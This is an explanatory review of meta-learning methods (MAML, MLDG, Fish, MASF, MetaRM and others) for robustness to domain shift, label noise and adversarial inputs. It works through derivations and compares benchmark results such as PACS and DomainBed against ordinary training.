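# Meta-learning for robustness to domain shift, label noise and adversarial attack: methods and evidence

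## What a meta-learning objective is, and the three kinds of failure it is meant to prevent

In meta-learning, or learning to learn, a model trains on many small learning problems so that it does well on the next one. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters until its predictions fit a body of data. Meta-learning adjusts what shapes this training, such as the model's starting parameters or the size of its learning steps, and scores each adjustment by how well the model does after it has learned. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, a survey by Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), traces the idea to 1987. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, the best-known meta-learning algorithm for neural networks.

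The original aim of meta-learning was to learn quickly from little data, for instance to recognize a new kind of object from one or five pictures. Researchers later reasoned that if the practice problems include the difficulties a model will face in use, a model that learns to handle them in practice may also handle them in use. They have tried this with data from an unfamiliar source (domain shift), wrong labels in the training data (label noise), and inputs altered by an attacker (adversarial attack).

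### From average loss to loss after learning

The baseline is ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM). ERM finds the parameters θ that minimize the average loss, (1/N) Σ loss(θ, x, y), over N examples, each an input x with a label y. If the examples come from several sources, ERM pools them.

A model with low average loss across many problems can still be poorly prepared to learn a new one. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) gives an example in which each problem is a sine wave with a random height and phase, and the learner sees a few points on the wave and has to predict the rest. The waves average to zero at every input, so the model with the lowest average loss always predicts zero. Many different networks do this, and average loss does not favor the ones that could learn a particular wave in a few steps.

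Meta-learning supplies that reason by treating a whole learning problem as a single training example. Each problem is called a *task* and is drawn from a *task distribution*. A task has a *support set*, from which the learner adapts, and a *query set*, on which the adapted learner is scored. The *inner loop* is the adaptation within one task. The *outer loop* changes the starting point, or whatever else the method learns, so that the learner performs better after its next adaptation.

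In MAML the inner loop is plain gradient descent. Write S(θ) for the loss on the support set and Q(θ) for the loss on the query set. One inner step with step size α gives

θ′ = θ − α∇S(θ)

and the outer loop minimizes Q(θ′), averaged over tasks. The algorithm computes the score at θ′, the parameters after the step, but it is θ that it changes. Once it has updated θ, it discards θ′ and draws new tasks. Keeping the two sets separate matters, because a learner that merely memorized its support set would still do badly on the query set; Nichol and colleagues liken the arrangement to cross-validation.

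A model with one parameter and one task shows the mechanism. Let S(θ) = ½(θ − 2)² and Q(θ) = ½(θ − 3)², and start from θ = 0 with α = 0.5.

- The support gradient is θ − 2 = −2, so the inner step gives θ′ = 0 − 0.5 × (−2) = 1.
- The query loss at θ′ is ½(1 − 3)² = 2. Before the step it was 4.5.
- The query gradient at θ′ is 1 − 3 = −2. This is the slope with respect to θ′, though, and the outer loop only controls θ.
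- Here θ′ = θ − 0.5(θ − 2) = 0.5θ + 1, so moving θ by one unit moves θ′ by half a unit. By the chain rule the outer gradient is −2 × 0.5 = −1.

The factor 0.5 is 1 − αS″(θ), where S″, the second derivative of the support loss, equals 1 here. First-order MAML drops the second derivative, which replaces the factor with 1 and makes the outer gradient −2.

The outer loop settles at θ = 4, because one inner step from 4 lands exactly on 3, where the query loss is zero. ERM on the two losses pooled would settle at 2.5. Compared with 2.5, starting at 4 gives a lower query loss after the inner step (0 against about 0.28) but a higher one without it (0.5 against 0.125). The objective therefore improves performance after an update and doesn't guarantee good performance before it. This matters for robustness because in some of the settings below nobody updates the model at the point of use, and the inner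 step is used only in training.

The inner loop does not have to use gradient descent. Hospedales and colleagues describe learners that take the support set as input and produce an adapted predictor in a single forward pass. In-context learners, which learn from examples in their input without changing their weights, belong to this family. Nor does a method strictly need many tasks. It can split one data set into a part for learning and a part for evaluation, and run many learning episodes on them. Methods whose outer loop learns how much weight to give each noisy training example usually work this way.

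### What the second derivatives cost

With d parameters, the second derivatives form a d × d matrix, the Hessian. A network with a million parameters would have a Hessian with a trillion entries, so nobody builds the full matrix. The chain rule requires only the product of the Hessian with one vector, the query gradient, which software can compute by differentiating a second time through the gradient computation. For a single step, the extra computation is moderate. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) puts one such product at about three times the computation of an ordinary gradient in the linear layers that dominate a transformer, the network type behind current language models. On the small image networks of 2017, Finn and colleagues sped up network computation by roughly 33% by leaving the product out.

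Longer inner loops take more time and memory because the outer gradient contains one factor of the form (I − α × Hessian) for every step, and the algorithm has to work back through all of them. *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives both time and memory as proportional to K × d for K inner steps. Working back through only the last few steps reduces both, but the same paper reports that the estimate stays inaccurate unless nearly all the steps are included. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (2025) describes an order of differentiation that saves memory by not storing the intermediate values of the inner backward pass.

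The other option is the first-order shortcut. It does little harm in the one-parameter example, since −2 and −1 have the same sign and both lead to θ = 4. It can do more harm with many tasks, because each task has its own curvature and hence its own factor. Dropping the factors changes how much each task counts in the sum, which may change the sum's direction. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) describes the resulting bias as irreducible. In the shortcut's favour, Finn and colleagues note that networks built from the common ReLU unit are close to linear over short distances, which suggests that most of the second derivatives may be near zero. One argument for keeping the second derivatives is that they steer training toward starting points where the gradients of different batches from a task point the same way.

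### Domain shift

A domain is a source of data with its own statistics, such as photographs, sketches, or the scans of one hospital. *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (Khoee, Yu and Feldt, 2024) defines a domain by p(x), how often each input occurs, and p(y|x), how probable each label is given the input. Domain shift is a difference between the training domains and the domain where the model is used. The difference can be in p(x), in p(y|x), or in both.

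*A change in inputs* (covariate shift) alters p(x) but not p(y|x). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the model was not trained on cartoons.

*A change in label frequencies* (label shift) alters p(y) but not p(x|y). Each class looks the same but becomes more or less common. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia epidemic, which makes the disease more common without changing its symptoms. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of patients with pneumonia cough and 10% of other patients do. If 0.1% of all patients have pneumonia, about 0.9% of those who cough have it. If 5% of all patients have pneumonia, about 32% of those who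 cough have it. Here p(y|x) changes only because the label frequencies change, so anyone who can estimate the new frequencies can correct the model without new labels.

*A change in the input-label relation itself* (concept shift) alters p(y|x) in a way that new frequencies do not explain. For example, a hospital might adopt a different definition of the disease. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) mentions the extreme case of a two-class problem whose labels all flip, so that every previously correct answer becomes wrong. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in this relation. Papers that claim robustness to domain shift should therefore specify which changes they mean.

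The data a learner gets from the new domain matters as much as what has changed. In *domain adaptation*, the learner can adjust to data from the new domain, usually with few or no labels, while in *domain generalization* it gets no such data and does not adjust. Khoee and colleagues illustrate domain generalization with PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches that share seven classes. A model might train on the first three styles and be tested on sketches. The benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020) distinguishes a further case, in which the training and test domains are the same but their proportions differ. The usual measure there is worst-case accuracy, the accuracy on the domain where the model does worst, because a good average can hide poor performance on a small group.

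### Label noise

Label noise means that some training labels are wrong, while the inputs and the test labels are correct. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, cite estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of labels in real-world data sets are wrong. ERM has no protection against label noise because it fits wrong labels just as it fits correct ones, and large networks can memorize the wrong labels.

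Song and colleagues classify label errors by what the probability of an error depends on. Under random (symmetric) noise with rate τ and c classes, a label stays correct with probability 1 − τ and changes to each of the other classes with probability τ/(c − 1). Under class-dependent (asymmetric) noise, some confusions are more likely than others, so a dog is mislabelled as a cat more often than as a fish. Under input-dependent noise, the probability also varies with the example, so a dark photograph of a small dog is mislabelled more often than a clear one of a large dog.

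These kinds of noise differ a lot in difficulty at the same overall rate. With ten classes and random noise, the correct label remains the most common one for every class until the noise rate reaches 90%. If all the errors for a class go to one other class, the wrong label becomes more common than the right one once the rate passes 50%. Input-dependent noise has no such threshold, because a data set with 10% wrong labels overall can contain a region of the input space where most labels are wrong. A learner cannot tell from the noisy data alone whether the labels in that region are mistakes or reflect a real regularity. Many methods therefore rely on a *clean set*, a small number of examples with trusted labels.

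### Attacks on inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, within a stated limit, to cause an error. For images, the limit is commonly a number ε, the most that any single pixel value may change. The definition includes a limit because without one, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and claim success.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a training objective. ERM minimizes the average loss on unaltered inputs, while their objective minimizes the average of the largest loss that any allowed alteration of each input can produce. Like MAML, it has an inner and an outer problem, but its inner problem is to find the alteration of the input that produces the largest loss, whereas MAML's inner loop changes the learner.

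Finding the worst alteration exactly is infeasible for a large network, so an attack algorithm approximates it. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), outlined below.

1. Start from the original input, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with the model's parameters held fixed.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss.
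4. If a pixel has moved further than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2.

If a pixel starts at 0.50, the limit is 0.03 and each step is 0.01, four steps upward would reach 0.54, so the projection returns the pixel to 0.53. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is its accuracy on inputs altered by a stated attack. An allowed alteration may fool the model even if PGD fails to find it, so robust accuracy under PGD is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that attacks using only gradients will not find much stronger alterations than PGD does. Experiments support this conjecture, but it is unproven and does not cover other kinds of attack.

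The US standards institute NIST (2025) also classifies attacks by when they happen, separating *evasion*, in which the attacker alters inputs to a finished model, from *poisoning*, in which the attacker tampers with the data, the labels or the model during training. PGD as described here is an evasion attack. Training labels flipped by an attacker look like label noise, but they are chosen to do damage, so a method built for accidental errors may not cope with them. NIST also distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the system in full, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about it and may only be able to send queries. Running PGD directly on a model requires its gradients, so the attacker must know a good deal about the model.

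The three failures are closely related, although they have separate literatures. With label noise, the relation between inputs and labels differs between training and use because some training labels are wrong. An adversarial test set changes the inputs but keeps the labels fixed. Unlike in ordinary covariate shift, this change depends on the model. An attacker alters inputs to confuse a particular classifier, whereas a new hospital doesn't select its patients for that purpose. The table gives a typical way to build each failure into a task.

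| Failure | Support set | Query set |
|---|---|---|
| Domain shift | Data from some of the training domains | Data from a training domain held back for the purpose |
| Label noise | Examples with unreliable labels | Examples from the clean set |
| Attack | A few unaltered labelled examples | Inputs altered within ε |

The setup can vary, and an attacker might also alter the support set, for example. In every case, the outer loop favours learners that do well on the query set despite the domain shift, label noise or attack.

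### The argument for practising on trouble

Behind all these methods stands one argument, and it needs three premises.

1. **Resemblance.** The practice tasks resemble the trouble that the model meets in use.
2. **Training success.** Meta-training finds a learner that handles the practice tasks.
3. **Carry-over.** The learner's ability extends to trouble that it did not practise.

The less the practice tasks resemble the real shift, noise or attack, the more the argument depends on robustness carrying over from one to the other. If the match were perfect, nothing would have to carry over. Even if all three premises hold, meta-learning may not have been worth the extra effort, because ERM on the same data might have produced an equally robust model. Every test of the argument therefore needs a well-tuned ERM baseline.

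There would be evidence against *resemblance* if a learner coped with simulated problems, failed on natural ones, and improved once the simulation became more realistic. There is reason to expect this with label noise. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) notes that a common method for simulating input-dependent noise uses a neural network's prediction errors, so it imitates the mistakes of networks, while people may mislabel different pictures. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) measures resemblance directly. It compares two ways of choosing practice tasks, one uniform and one that favours variety, and computes how similar each selection is to the test tasks. This kind of comparison can show whether variety helps in itself or only when it brings the practice tasks closer to the test tasks.

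*Training success* fails if the learner does badly on new tasks from the distribution it practised on. It may never have learned the practice tasks, perhaps because the first-order shortcut gave the outer loop inaccurate gradients. Or it may have learned only those tasks, which Hospedales and colleagues call meta-overfitting and consider relatively common when practice tasks are few. Meta-overfitting is a real risk in domain generalization. PACS, for example, provides only three training domains to hold back in turn, however many tasks a researcher creates from them.

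A result shows a failure of *carry-over* only if the model succeeds on new tasks of the kind it trained on and fails on tasks of another kind. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formally defines separate errors for new tasks from the training environment and tasks from a different environment. If only the second error is large, training worked but carry-over failed. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) applies the same logic to transformers, training them on tasks from one part of the space of possible tasks and testing them outside that part. The corresponding test for label noise uses a type of error absent from training, and the test for domain shift uses a domain far from all the training domains. Khoee and colleagues name such distant domains as a main difficulty.

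Attacks are the hardest test of carry-over, because an attacker can study the defence first and then choose something it was not trained on, such as a different attack algorithm, a larger ε, or a kind of alteration that ε does not measure. NIST cautions that many defences are used without proof because they appear to work in practice, and that they may fail against attacks nobody has yet devised. Testing a defence only against the attack used in training does not show whether its robustness carries over to other attacks.

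## Training on simulated domain shift

Training can prepare a model for an unfamiliar domain by treating one of the known domains as unfamiliar. *Learning to Generalize* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2018) introduced an algorithm based on this idea, called meta-learning domain generalization (MLDG). MLDG changes only how a network is trained and adds no parameters.

### A trial step on some domains, judged on another

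Each iteration starts from the current parameters Θ and has five steps.

1. Split the training domains into support domains and query domains. With three training domains, two might serve as support and one as query.
2. Compute the average loss F(Θ) on a batch from the support domains, and its gradient F′(Θ).
3. Take a trial step, Θ′ = Θ − αF′(Θ).
4. Compute the loss G(Θ′) on a batch from the query domains.
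5. Return to Θ and change it so as to lower F(Θ) + βG(Θ − αF′(Θ)), where β sets the weight of the query loss.

MAML's objective contains only the loss after the step, but MLDG also includes F(Θ), the loss before it, because the model will be used without an adaptation step. In the one-parameter example of the previous section, where MAML converges to 4 and ERM to 2.5, MLDG with β = 1 converges to 2.4, or to 2.5 if the two losses alternate as support and query. The trial step gives no improvement over ERM in this example, so any benefit must come from larger models, where many solutions fit the training domains about equally well.

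A Taylor expansion shows which of those solutions MLDG favours. Near Θ, a straight-line approximation gives G(Θ + d) ≈ G(Θ) + G′(Θ)·d for a small move d. The trial step is the move d = −αF′(Θ), so

G(Θ − αF′(Θ)) ≈ G(Θ) − αG′(Θ)·F′(Θ)

and the full objective becomes

F(Θ) + βG(Θ) − βα F′(Θ)·G′(Θ).

The first two terms are the ordinary losses on the two groups of domains. The third rewards gradients that point in similar directions. For example, when α = 0.1, β = 1 and F′ = (1, 0), a query gradient of G′ = (0.6, 0.8) gives a dot product of 0.6, and the third term lowers the objective by 0.06. If G′ = (−0.6, 0.8), the dot product is −0.6 and the term raises the objective by 0.06. Both query gradients have length 1, but a step that helps the support domains also helps the query domain only in the first case. The sum of the two losses does not measure this difference.

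The dot product shrinks to zero wherever both losses are flat, so this term stops influencing a network that already fits every training domain perfectly. Any effect it has must come earlier in training. Li and colleagues similarly describe the effect as a route along which the same direction of change improves performance on both groups of domains.

### The first experiments

The simplest experiment used nine artificial domains with two classes. The underlying boundary between the classes is a straight diagonal line, but each domain's boundary curves away from it differently. A small network trained on eight of the domains learned a boundary that curved in one corner with ERM and a nearly straight one with MLDG. The evidence consists of plots of the boundaries, with no accuracy figures.

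The main test was PACS, which has 9,991 images in four styles. The researchers trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, starting each time from AlexNet, an older image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They also ran MLDG with α = 0, which removes the trial step and leaves only the sum of the losses. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test domain | ERM | MLDG with α = 0 | MLDG |
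|---|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 64.91 | 64.37 | 66.23 |
| Cartoon | 64.28 | 65.39 | 66.88 |
| Photo | 86.67 | 86.67 | 88.00 |
| Sketch | 53.08 | 55.29 | 58.96 |
| Average | 67.24 | 67.93 | 70.01 |

Without the trial step, about 2.1 of the 2.8 points gained over ERM disappear, so on these figures that step accounts for most of the gain. The results include no spread over repeated runs, so the 0.8-point lead over the best earlier method (69.21%) is hard to judge. A variant that directly rewards the cosine of the angle between the two gradients reached only 68.43%. This counts slightly against the Taylor explanation, since a method that targets agreement explicitly might have been expected to do at least as well. However, the cosine ignores the length of the gradients, so the two versions reward slightly different things.

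Li and colleagues also applied MLDG to reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error and the loss is the negative of its reward. In Cart-Pole, the policy moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns one point per time step, up to 200. The experiment used nine domains with different pole lengths, six for training and three for testing. Over ten repeats, MLDG averaged 165.3 on the test poles, compared with 97.4 for a baseline policy trained on the pooled training domains. That baseline was very unstable (±73), and a policy trained on a single random domain did better, at 133.7. When cart mass varied too, MLDG scored 170.8 and the pooled baseline 144.2.

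In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the domains differ in hill height. MLDG and the pooled baseline each failed in 5% of trials. In successful trials, MLDG needed about 126 steps and the baseline about 141. A variant of MLDG that penalizes large query gradients had been the best method on pole length (175.3), but it failed every Mountain Car trial.

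### What later methods learn instead

In MLDG, the outer loop adjusts the model itself, but an outer loop can also adjust something that shapes the model's training. *MetaReg* (Balaji, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa, 2018) uses it to learn a regularizer, a penalty added to the training loss. The penalty has the form Σ φᵢ|θᵢ|, where the θᵢ are the weights of the classifier on top of a shared feature extractor. A large φᵢ pushes θᵢ toward zero.

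*Meta-learning and data augmentation for mass-generalised jet taggers*, a particle-physics application from 2021, describes how the φᵢ are learned. The algorithm trains a copy of the classifier for a few steps on domain a with the penalty, measures its loss on domain b without the penalty, and adjusts φ to lower that loss. With a single inner step, the chain rule shows that φᵢ rises exactly when a larger |θᵢ| would increase the loss on b, so the penalty learns to suppress weights that help on one domain and hurt on another. Once φ is final, the algorithm trains a new classifier from random initialization on all the training domains with the penalty.

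MetaReg needs one φᵢ for every weight it regularizes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Feature-Critic Networks for Heterogeneous Domain Generalisation*, considered this impractical for a whole feature extractor because it would double the number of parameters. They instead learn an auxiliary loss, computed by a small network called the critic, which takes in the features of a batch and outputs one non-negative number. At each iteration, the algorithm makes two trial updates of the feature extractor, one with the ordinary loss alone and one that adds the critic's loss. It then compares the two updated extractors' losses on the query domains and adjusts the critic so that the second update does better. In the experiment on rotated digits, the critic was harmful at first, then helped, and made no difference toward the end of training.

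Because the critic works on features, the new domain can also have new classes. Li and colleagues (2019) trained on six image collections, including traffic signs and handwritten characters. They then froze the features and fitted a simple classifier on four other collections, including aircraft and flowers. Accuracy averaged 42.3%, compared with 40.3% for features from pooled training and 38.7% for the original ImageNet features.

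A third option is to specify how the features should look after the trial step. *Domain Generalization via Model-Agnostic Learning of Semantic Features* (Dou, Castro and colleagues, 2019) introduces MASF, which computes two additional losses at the updated parameters.

- *Class relations.* For each class in each domain, the algorithm averages the features and computes the class probabilities the model assigns to that average. It penalizes differences between the support and query domains. If the model finds cartoon dogs more like horses than like houses, the same should hold for dogs in sketches.
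- *Clustering.* A second loss pulls examples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, whatever domain they come from.

On PACS with AlexNet, MASF averaged 75.21% and ERM 71.70%. Using the two losses without any simulated shift gave 73.88%, and using the trial step without the two losses gave 72.52%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the two losses, and less from the trial step. MASF's advantage over ERM shrank with stronger networks, from 3.5 points with AlexNet to 1.8 with the more modern ResNet-18 and 1.5 with ResNet-50. On brain scans from four clinical centres, MASF improved the overlap between predicted and true tissue regions by 0.2 to 1.3 points, depending on which centre was held out.

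The next table collects the average PACS accuracies with AlexNet, each beside the ERM baseline from the same paper.

| Method | Reported by | ERM | Method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLDG | Li and colleagues (2018) | 67.24 | 70.01 | 2.77 |
| MLDG, rerun | Dou and colleagues (2019) | 71.70 | 72.52 | 0.82 |
| MetaReg, rerun | Li and colleagues (2019) | 68.7 | 69.9 | 1.2 |
| Feature-Critic | Li and colleagues (2019) | 68.7 | 70.4 | 1.7 |
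| Feature-Critic, more training data | Li and colleagues (2019) | 69.11 | 72.10 | 2.99 |
| MASF | Dou and colleagues (2019) | 71.70 | 75.21 | 3.51 |

The ERM baselines differ by up to 4.5 points, which is more than any method gains over its own baseline, and the highest baseline beats the original MLDG result. Some of the difference comes from the data. Some papers also train on the validation images and others don't, and *Learning to Balance Specificity and Invariance for In and Out of Domain* (2020) notes that the official PACS split changed after MetaReg appeared, so MetaReg's published 72.62% is not directly comparable with later figures. In the rerun of MLDG, accuracy on sketches fell from 61.1% to 59.9%, although sketches had shown the largest gain in the original experiment.

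### Gradient agreement without second derivatives

If agreement between gradients helps, an algorithm could aim for it directly. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (Shi, Seely and colleagues, 2021) subtracts from the ERM loss a multiple of the average dot product between the gradients of every pair of domains. Optimizing this requires second derivatives, so the paper proposes an approximation called Fish that takes less computation. Fish copies the model, updates the copy with one ordinary gradient step on each domain in random order, and then moves the original parameters part of the way toward the copy's.

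Two domains are enough to show why this works. Let g₁ and g₂ be their gradients at the starting point, and H₁ and H₂ their Hessians. After a step of size α on the first domain, the gradient of the second has changed to about g₂ − αH₂g₁. Together the two steps move the copy by

−α(g₁ + g₂) + α²H₂g₁.

Averaged over both orders, the last term is ½α²(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂), which is ½α² times the gradient of g₁·g₂. A series of plain gradient steps thus pushes toward a larger dot product. Nichol and colleagues had found the same effect for batches from a single task. Fish instead draws each batch from a different domain. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) calls MLDG conceptually similar to Fish. The method in *Domain-Generalization to Improve Learning in Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2025) matches the gradient at the current parameters with the gradient at slightly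 perturbed ones.

Fish does very well on problems designed to make ERM fail. In one of them, a stable feature predicts the label with 93% accuracy in every domain, and each training domain also has its own feature that predicts the label better there but is useless elsewhere. ERM reached 97% in training and 57% on the test domain, while Fish reached 93% on both. In another, the model has to tell squares from ovals, and each training domain has its own pair of colours that reveals the shape. The same colours appear in the test images but no longer predict shape. Fish scored over 90% with ten or more training domains. ERM stayed near chance with up to 20 domains but reached 95% with 40 or more, so training on more domains can evidently provide some of the same benefit as Fish.

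The results on natural data are less clear. Shi and colleagues tested Fish on six WILDS data sets, and it beat ERM on four of them. The biggest difference was on a set of online comments, where Fish had a worst-case accuracy of 72.8%, against 56.0% for ERM and 69.1% for GroupDRO, which trains on the worst-performing group. On wildlife photographs from 324 camera locations, Fish scored 22.0 and ERM 31.0 on a measure that averages over species. The researchers suspect that methods of this kind work less well when there are many domains. On DomainBed, the benchmark collection discussed in the next section, Fish averaged 67.1% and ERM 67.0%.

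### When there is only one training domain

All of these methods need at least two training domains to split. With only one, a method has to create its own shifted data. *Meta-causal Learning for Single Domain Generalization* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) alters each training image with a random combination of transformations drawn from a set of 16, which includes changes in brightness, added noise and rotation. The model then learns to identify how an image was altered and to compensate for it.

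The algorithm applies each transformation in turn to the altered image, at several strengths, and records how much the predicted class probabilities change on average. The researchers call this change the causal effect of the transformation, though they are measuring the sensitivity of this particular classifier. A small network converts the 16 effects into weights for combining 16 learned corrections, which move the image's features back toward those of the original. The same procedure runs on every test image, so the model adjusts to each input while its parameters stay fixed. Unlike MLDG, the method uses no trial gradient step, and all its parts train together on one summed loss.

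On PACS, with one style for training and the other three for testing, the basic network averaged 54.97% accuracy. Adding the transformed images to its training data raised this to 67.32%. Correcting the features without first estimating the effects lowered it to 63.39%, while the full method reached 69.86%. The transformed images alone account for more than 12 of the roughly 15 points gained. The variety of transformations also mattered, as the full method reached only 60% to 62% with four of them.

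Chen and colleagues report their highest accuracy, 89.15%, on CIFAR10-C, a set of small photographs with added corruptions, after training on clean photographs. ERM reached 73.82%, and M-ADA, an earlier meta-learning method that generates its shifted domains adversarially, reached 80.36%. The model gave more weight to its noise correction as the Gaussian noise in the test images increased, but Gaussian noise was one of the 16 practice transformations. The test is therefore good evidence that the model can recognize a kind of shift it has practised, but weaker evidence about whether the skill carries over to other kinds.

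### Reward models for language models

Developers often tune a language model using a reward model, a second network that learns from human choices between pairs of responses and then scores new ones. During tuning, the language model's responses become less like those in the pairs. In *MetaRM*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and found that the differences between their scores became less spread out as training went on, which meant the reward model was losing its ability to tell responses apart. Their method adapts the trial step to this problem. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) had already presented some of the same material.

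The simulated shift is unusually realistic here, since the shifted data are responses from the drifting model itself. They have no human labels, so the trial step cannot lower an ordinary loss. It raises a quantity J that grows with the score differences between responses to the same prompt, giving θ′ = θ + ηJ′(θ). The algorithm then computes the gradient of the usual preference loss L at θ′, on the original labelled pairs, and applies it to θ. The same expansion as before gives

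L(θ′) ≈ L(θ) + ηL′(θ)·J′(θ).

Lowering this sum favours a negative dot product, meaning a step that better fits the human choices also widens the score differences on new responses. The update uses the first-order approximation, so it only partly follows the gradient of this expression.

The weak point is J, which rewards any difference in score, even one that ranks the worse response higher. Only the old pairs show which response people prefer. Dou and colleagues (2024) show that accuracy does not fall on held-out pairs of the old kind, but this does not measure accuracy on the shifted responses.

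They tested the method indirectly, by tuning the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 over several rounds and retraining the reward model on the same pairs each time. GPT-4 compared each round's model with the untuned one on 100 prompts per data set. On harmlessness, the tuned model won 44% of comparisons after the first round, 69% after the third and 64% after the fourth. On summaries, its win rate rose from 51% to 78% in the fourth round, then fell to 72%. With 100 prompts, a drop of five or six points is within sampling error, but the last round was worse on all three data sets, and human judges found the same. The best round beat a model tuned with PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning method, by 54% to 15% on harmlessness and 62% to 31% on summaries. But no baseline used repeated rounds with an ordinary reward model, so the extra rounds may account for some of the benefit.

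### A cue that every training domain shares

Shi and colleagues motivate gradient matching with the example of a classifier that tells cows from camels by whether the animal stands on grass or sand. Matching helps if the link between animal and background differs enough across the training domains. It may not help if cows appear mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand in every training domain, and the pattern reverses in the test domain.

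Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs, body shape and background, each coded as +1 if it suggests "cow" and −1 if it suggests "camel". Shape matches the true label in 75% of images in every domain. Background matches it in 90% of images in the first training domain, 80% in the second, and 10% in the test domain. With the standard logistic loss and both weights at zero, the gradient for each weight is −½ × (share of images where the input matches the label − share where it doesn't).

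- First training domain: (−0.25, −0.40)
- Second training domain: (−0.25, −0.30)
- Test domain: (−0.25, +0.40)

The dot product of the two training gradients is 0.0625 + 0.12 = 0.1825, with shape contributing the first term and background the second. Background appears to be the better cue by this measure of gradient agreement. Relying on it does harm in the test domain, but training uses no gradients from that domain.

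Colored MNIST, one of the DomainBed data sets, is built similarly, with digit colour in place of background. MLDG and Fish both average 51.6% accuracy on it and ERM averages 52.0%, while guessing between the two classes gives 50%. These averages include the easier cases in which the reversed domain is available for training, so accuracy on the reversed domain must be lower.

Shi and colleagues used the coloured squares and ovals to test why Fish learns to ignore colour. They ran Fish on ten domains but filled each batch at random from all of them, so that colour had the same relation to shape in every batch. Test accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, the same as ERM. Fish had therefore learned to ignore colour only because the relation between colour and shape differed between batches.

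*A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* argues that matching gradients encourages a model to use causal relations that hold in every domain. But matching gradients does not rule out a false cue whose relation to the label is identical in all the training domains, and no other method can detect such a cue by comparing those domains. Detecting it requires a training domain where the cue fails, or a transformation chosen because it breaks the cue. In the cow example, that transformation would have to replace the background, which none of the 16 transformations used by Chen and colleagues does.

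## Simulated domain shift compared with ordinary training

The papers on PACS used such different ERM baselines that their results cannot show whether simulating domain shift helps. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of data sets with one training procedure for every algorithm, and found that MLDG and ERM did about equally well.

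### The DomainBed experiment

DomainBed has seven image data sets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST contain handwritten digits that have been artificially coloured or rotated. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet mix photographs with other styles such as drawings. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from different camera locations.

The nine algorithms include ERM and MLDG. Of the other seven, one gives more weight to domains with larger errors, one blends examples from different domains, and five are designed to learn features, or a classifier on top of them, that match across domains. Except on the digits, where the network was smaller, every algorithm used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and the same random crops, flips and colour changes.

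Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain of each data set in turn and trained on the rest. For each held-out domain, they tried every algorithm with 20 random combinations of hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as learning rate). They repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits, so that a lucky search would show up as variation between repeats. In all, they trained 45,900 networks.

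There is no obvious way to choose among the 20 combinations without data from the test domain. The study compared three rules for choosing.

- *Validation on the training domains.* Set aside 20% of each training domain, pool these parts, and choose the model with the highest accuracy on them.
- *Leave one domain out.* Hold back each training domain in turn, train on the others, and choose the hyperparameters with the best average accuracy on the held-back domains. Then retrain on all of them.
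- *Validation on the test domain.* Choose the model that does best on a sample from the test domain itself. This is an "oracle" rule, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark. They limited it to one look per combination, at the end of training.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the seven data sets.

| Selection rule | ERM | MLDG | Best of the nine |
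|---|---|---|---|
| Validation on the training domains | 67.0 | 66.8 | 67.2 |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8 | 64.2 | 64.7 |
| Validation on the test domain | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.4 |

Averaged across datasets, MLDG was within half a point of ERM under every model-selection rule, and no algorithm beat ERM by more than a point. With validation on the training domains, MLDG was ahead of ERM on Office-Home (68.2% against 67.5%) and DomainNet (41.8% against 41.2%), but behind on Terra Incognita (46.1% against 47.2%). It was also 0.9 points behind on PACS, where it had originally gained 2.8 points over ERM.

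Its 0.4-point lead in the second row comes mostly from Colored MNIST, where it scored 36.9% and ERM scored 34.2%. Random guessing would score 50%, so both must have relied on a misleading cue in at least one test domain.

### Choosing hyperparameters means guessing the shift

Each rule makes an assumption about the test domain. Validating on the training domains assumes that the test domain resembles them. Leaving one domain out assumes that all the domains, including the test domain, come from one wider population. MLDG makes much the same assumption.

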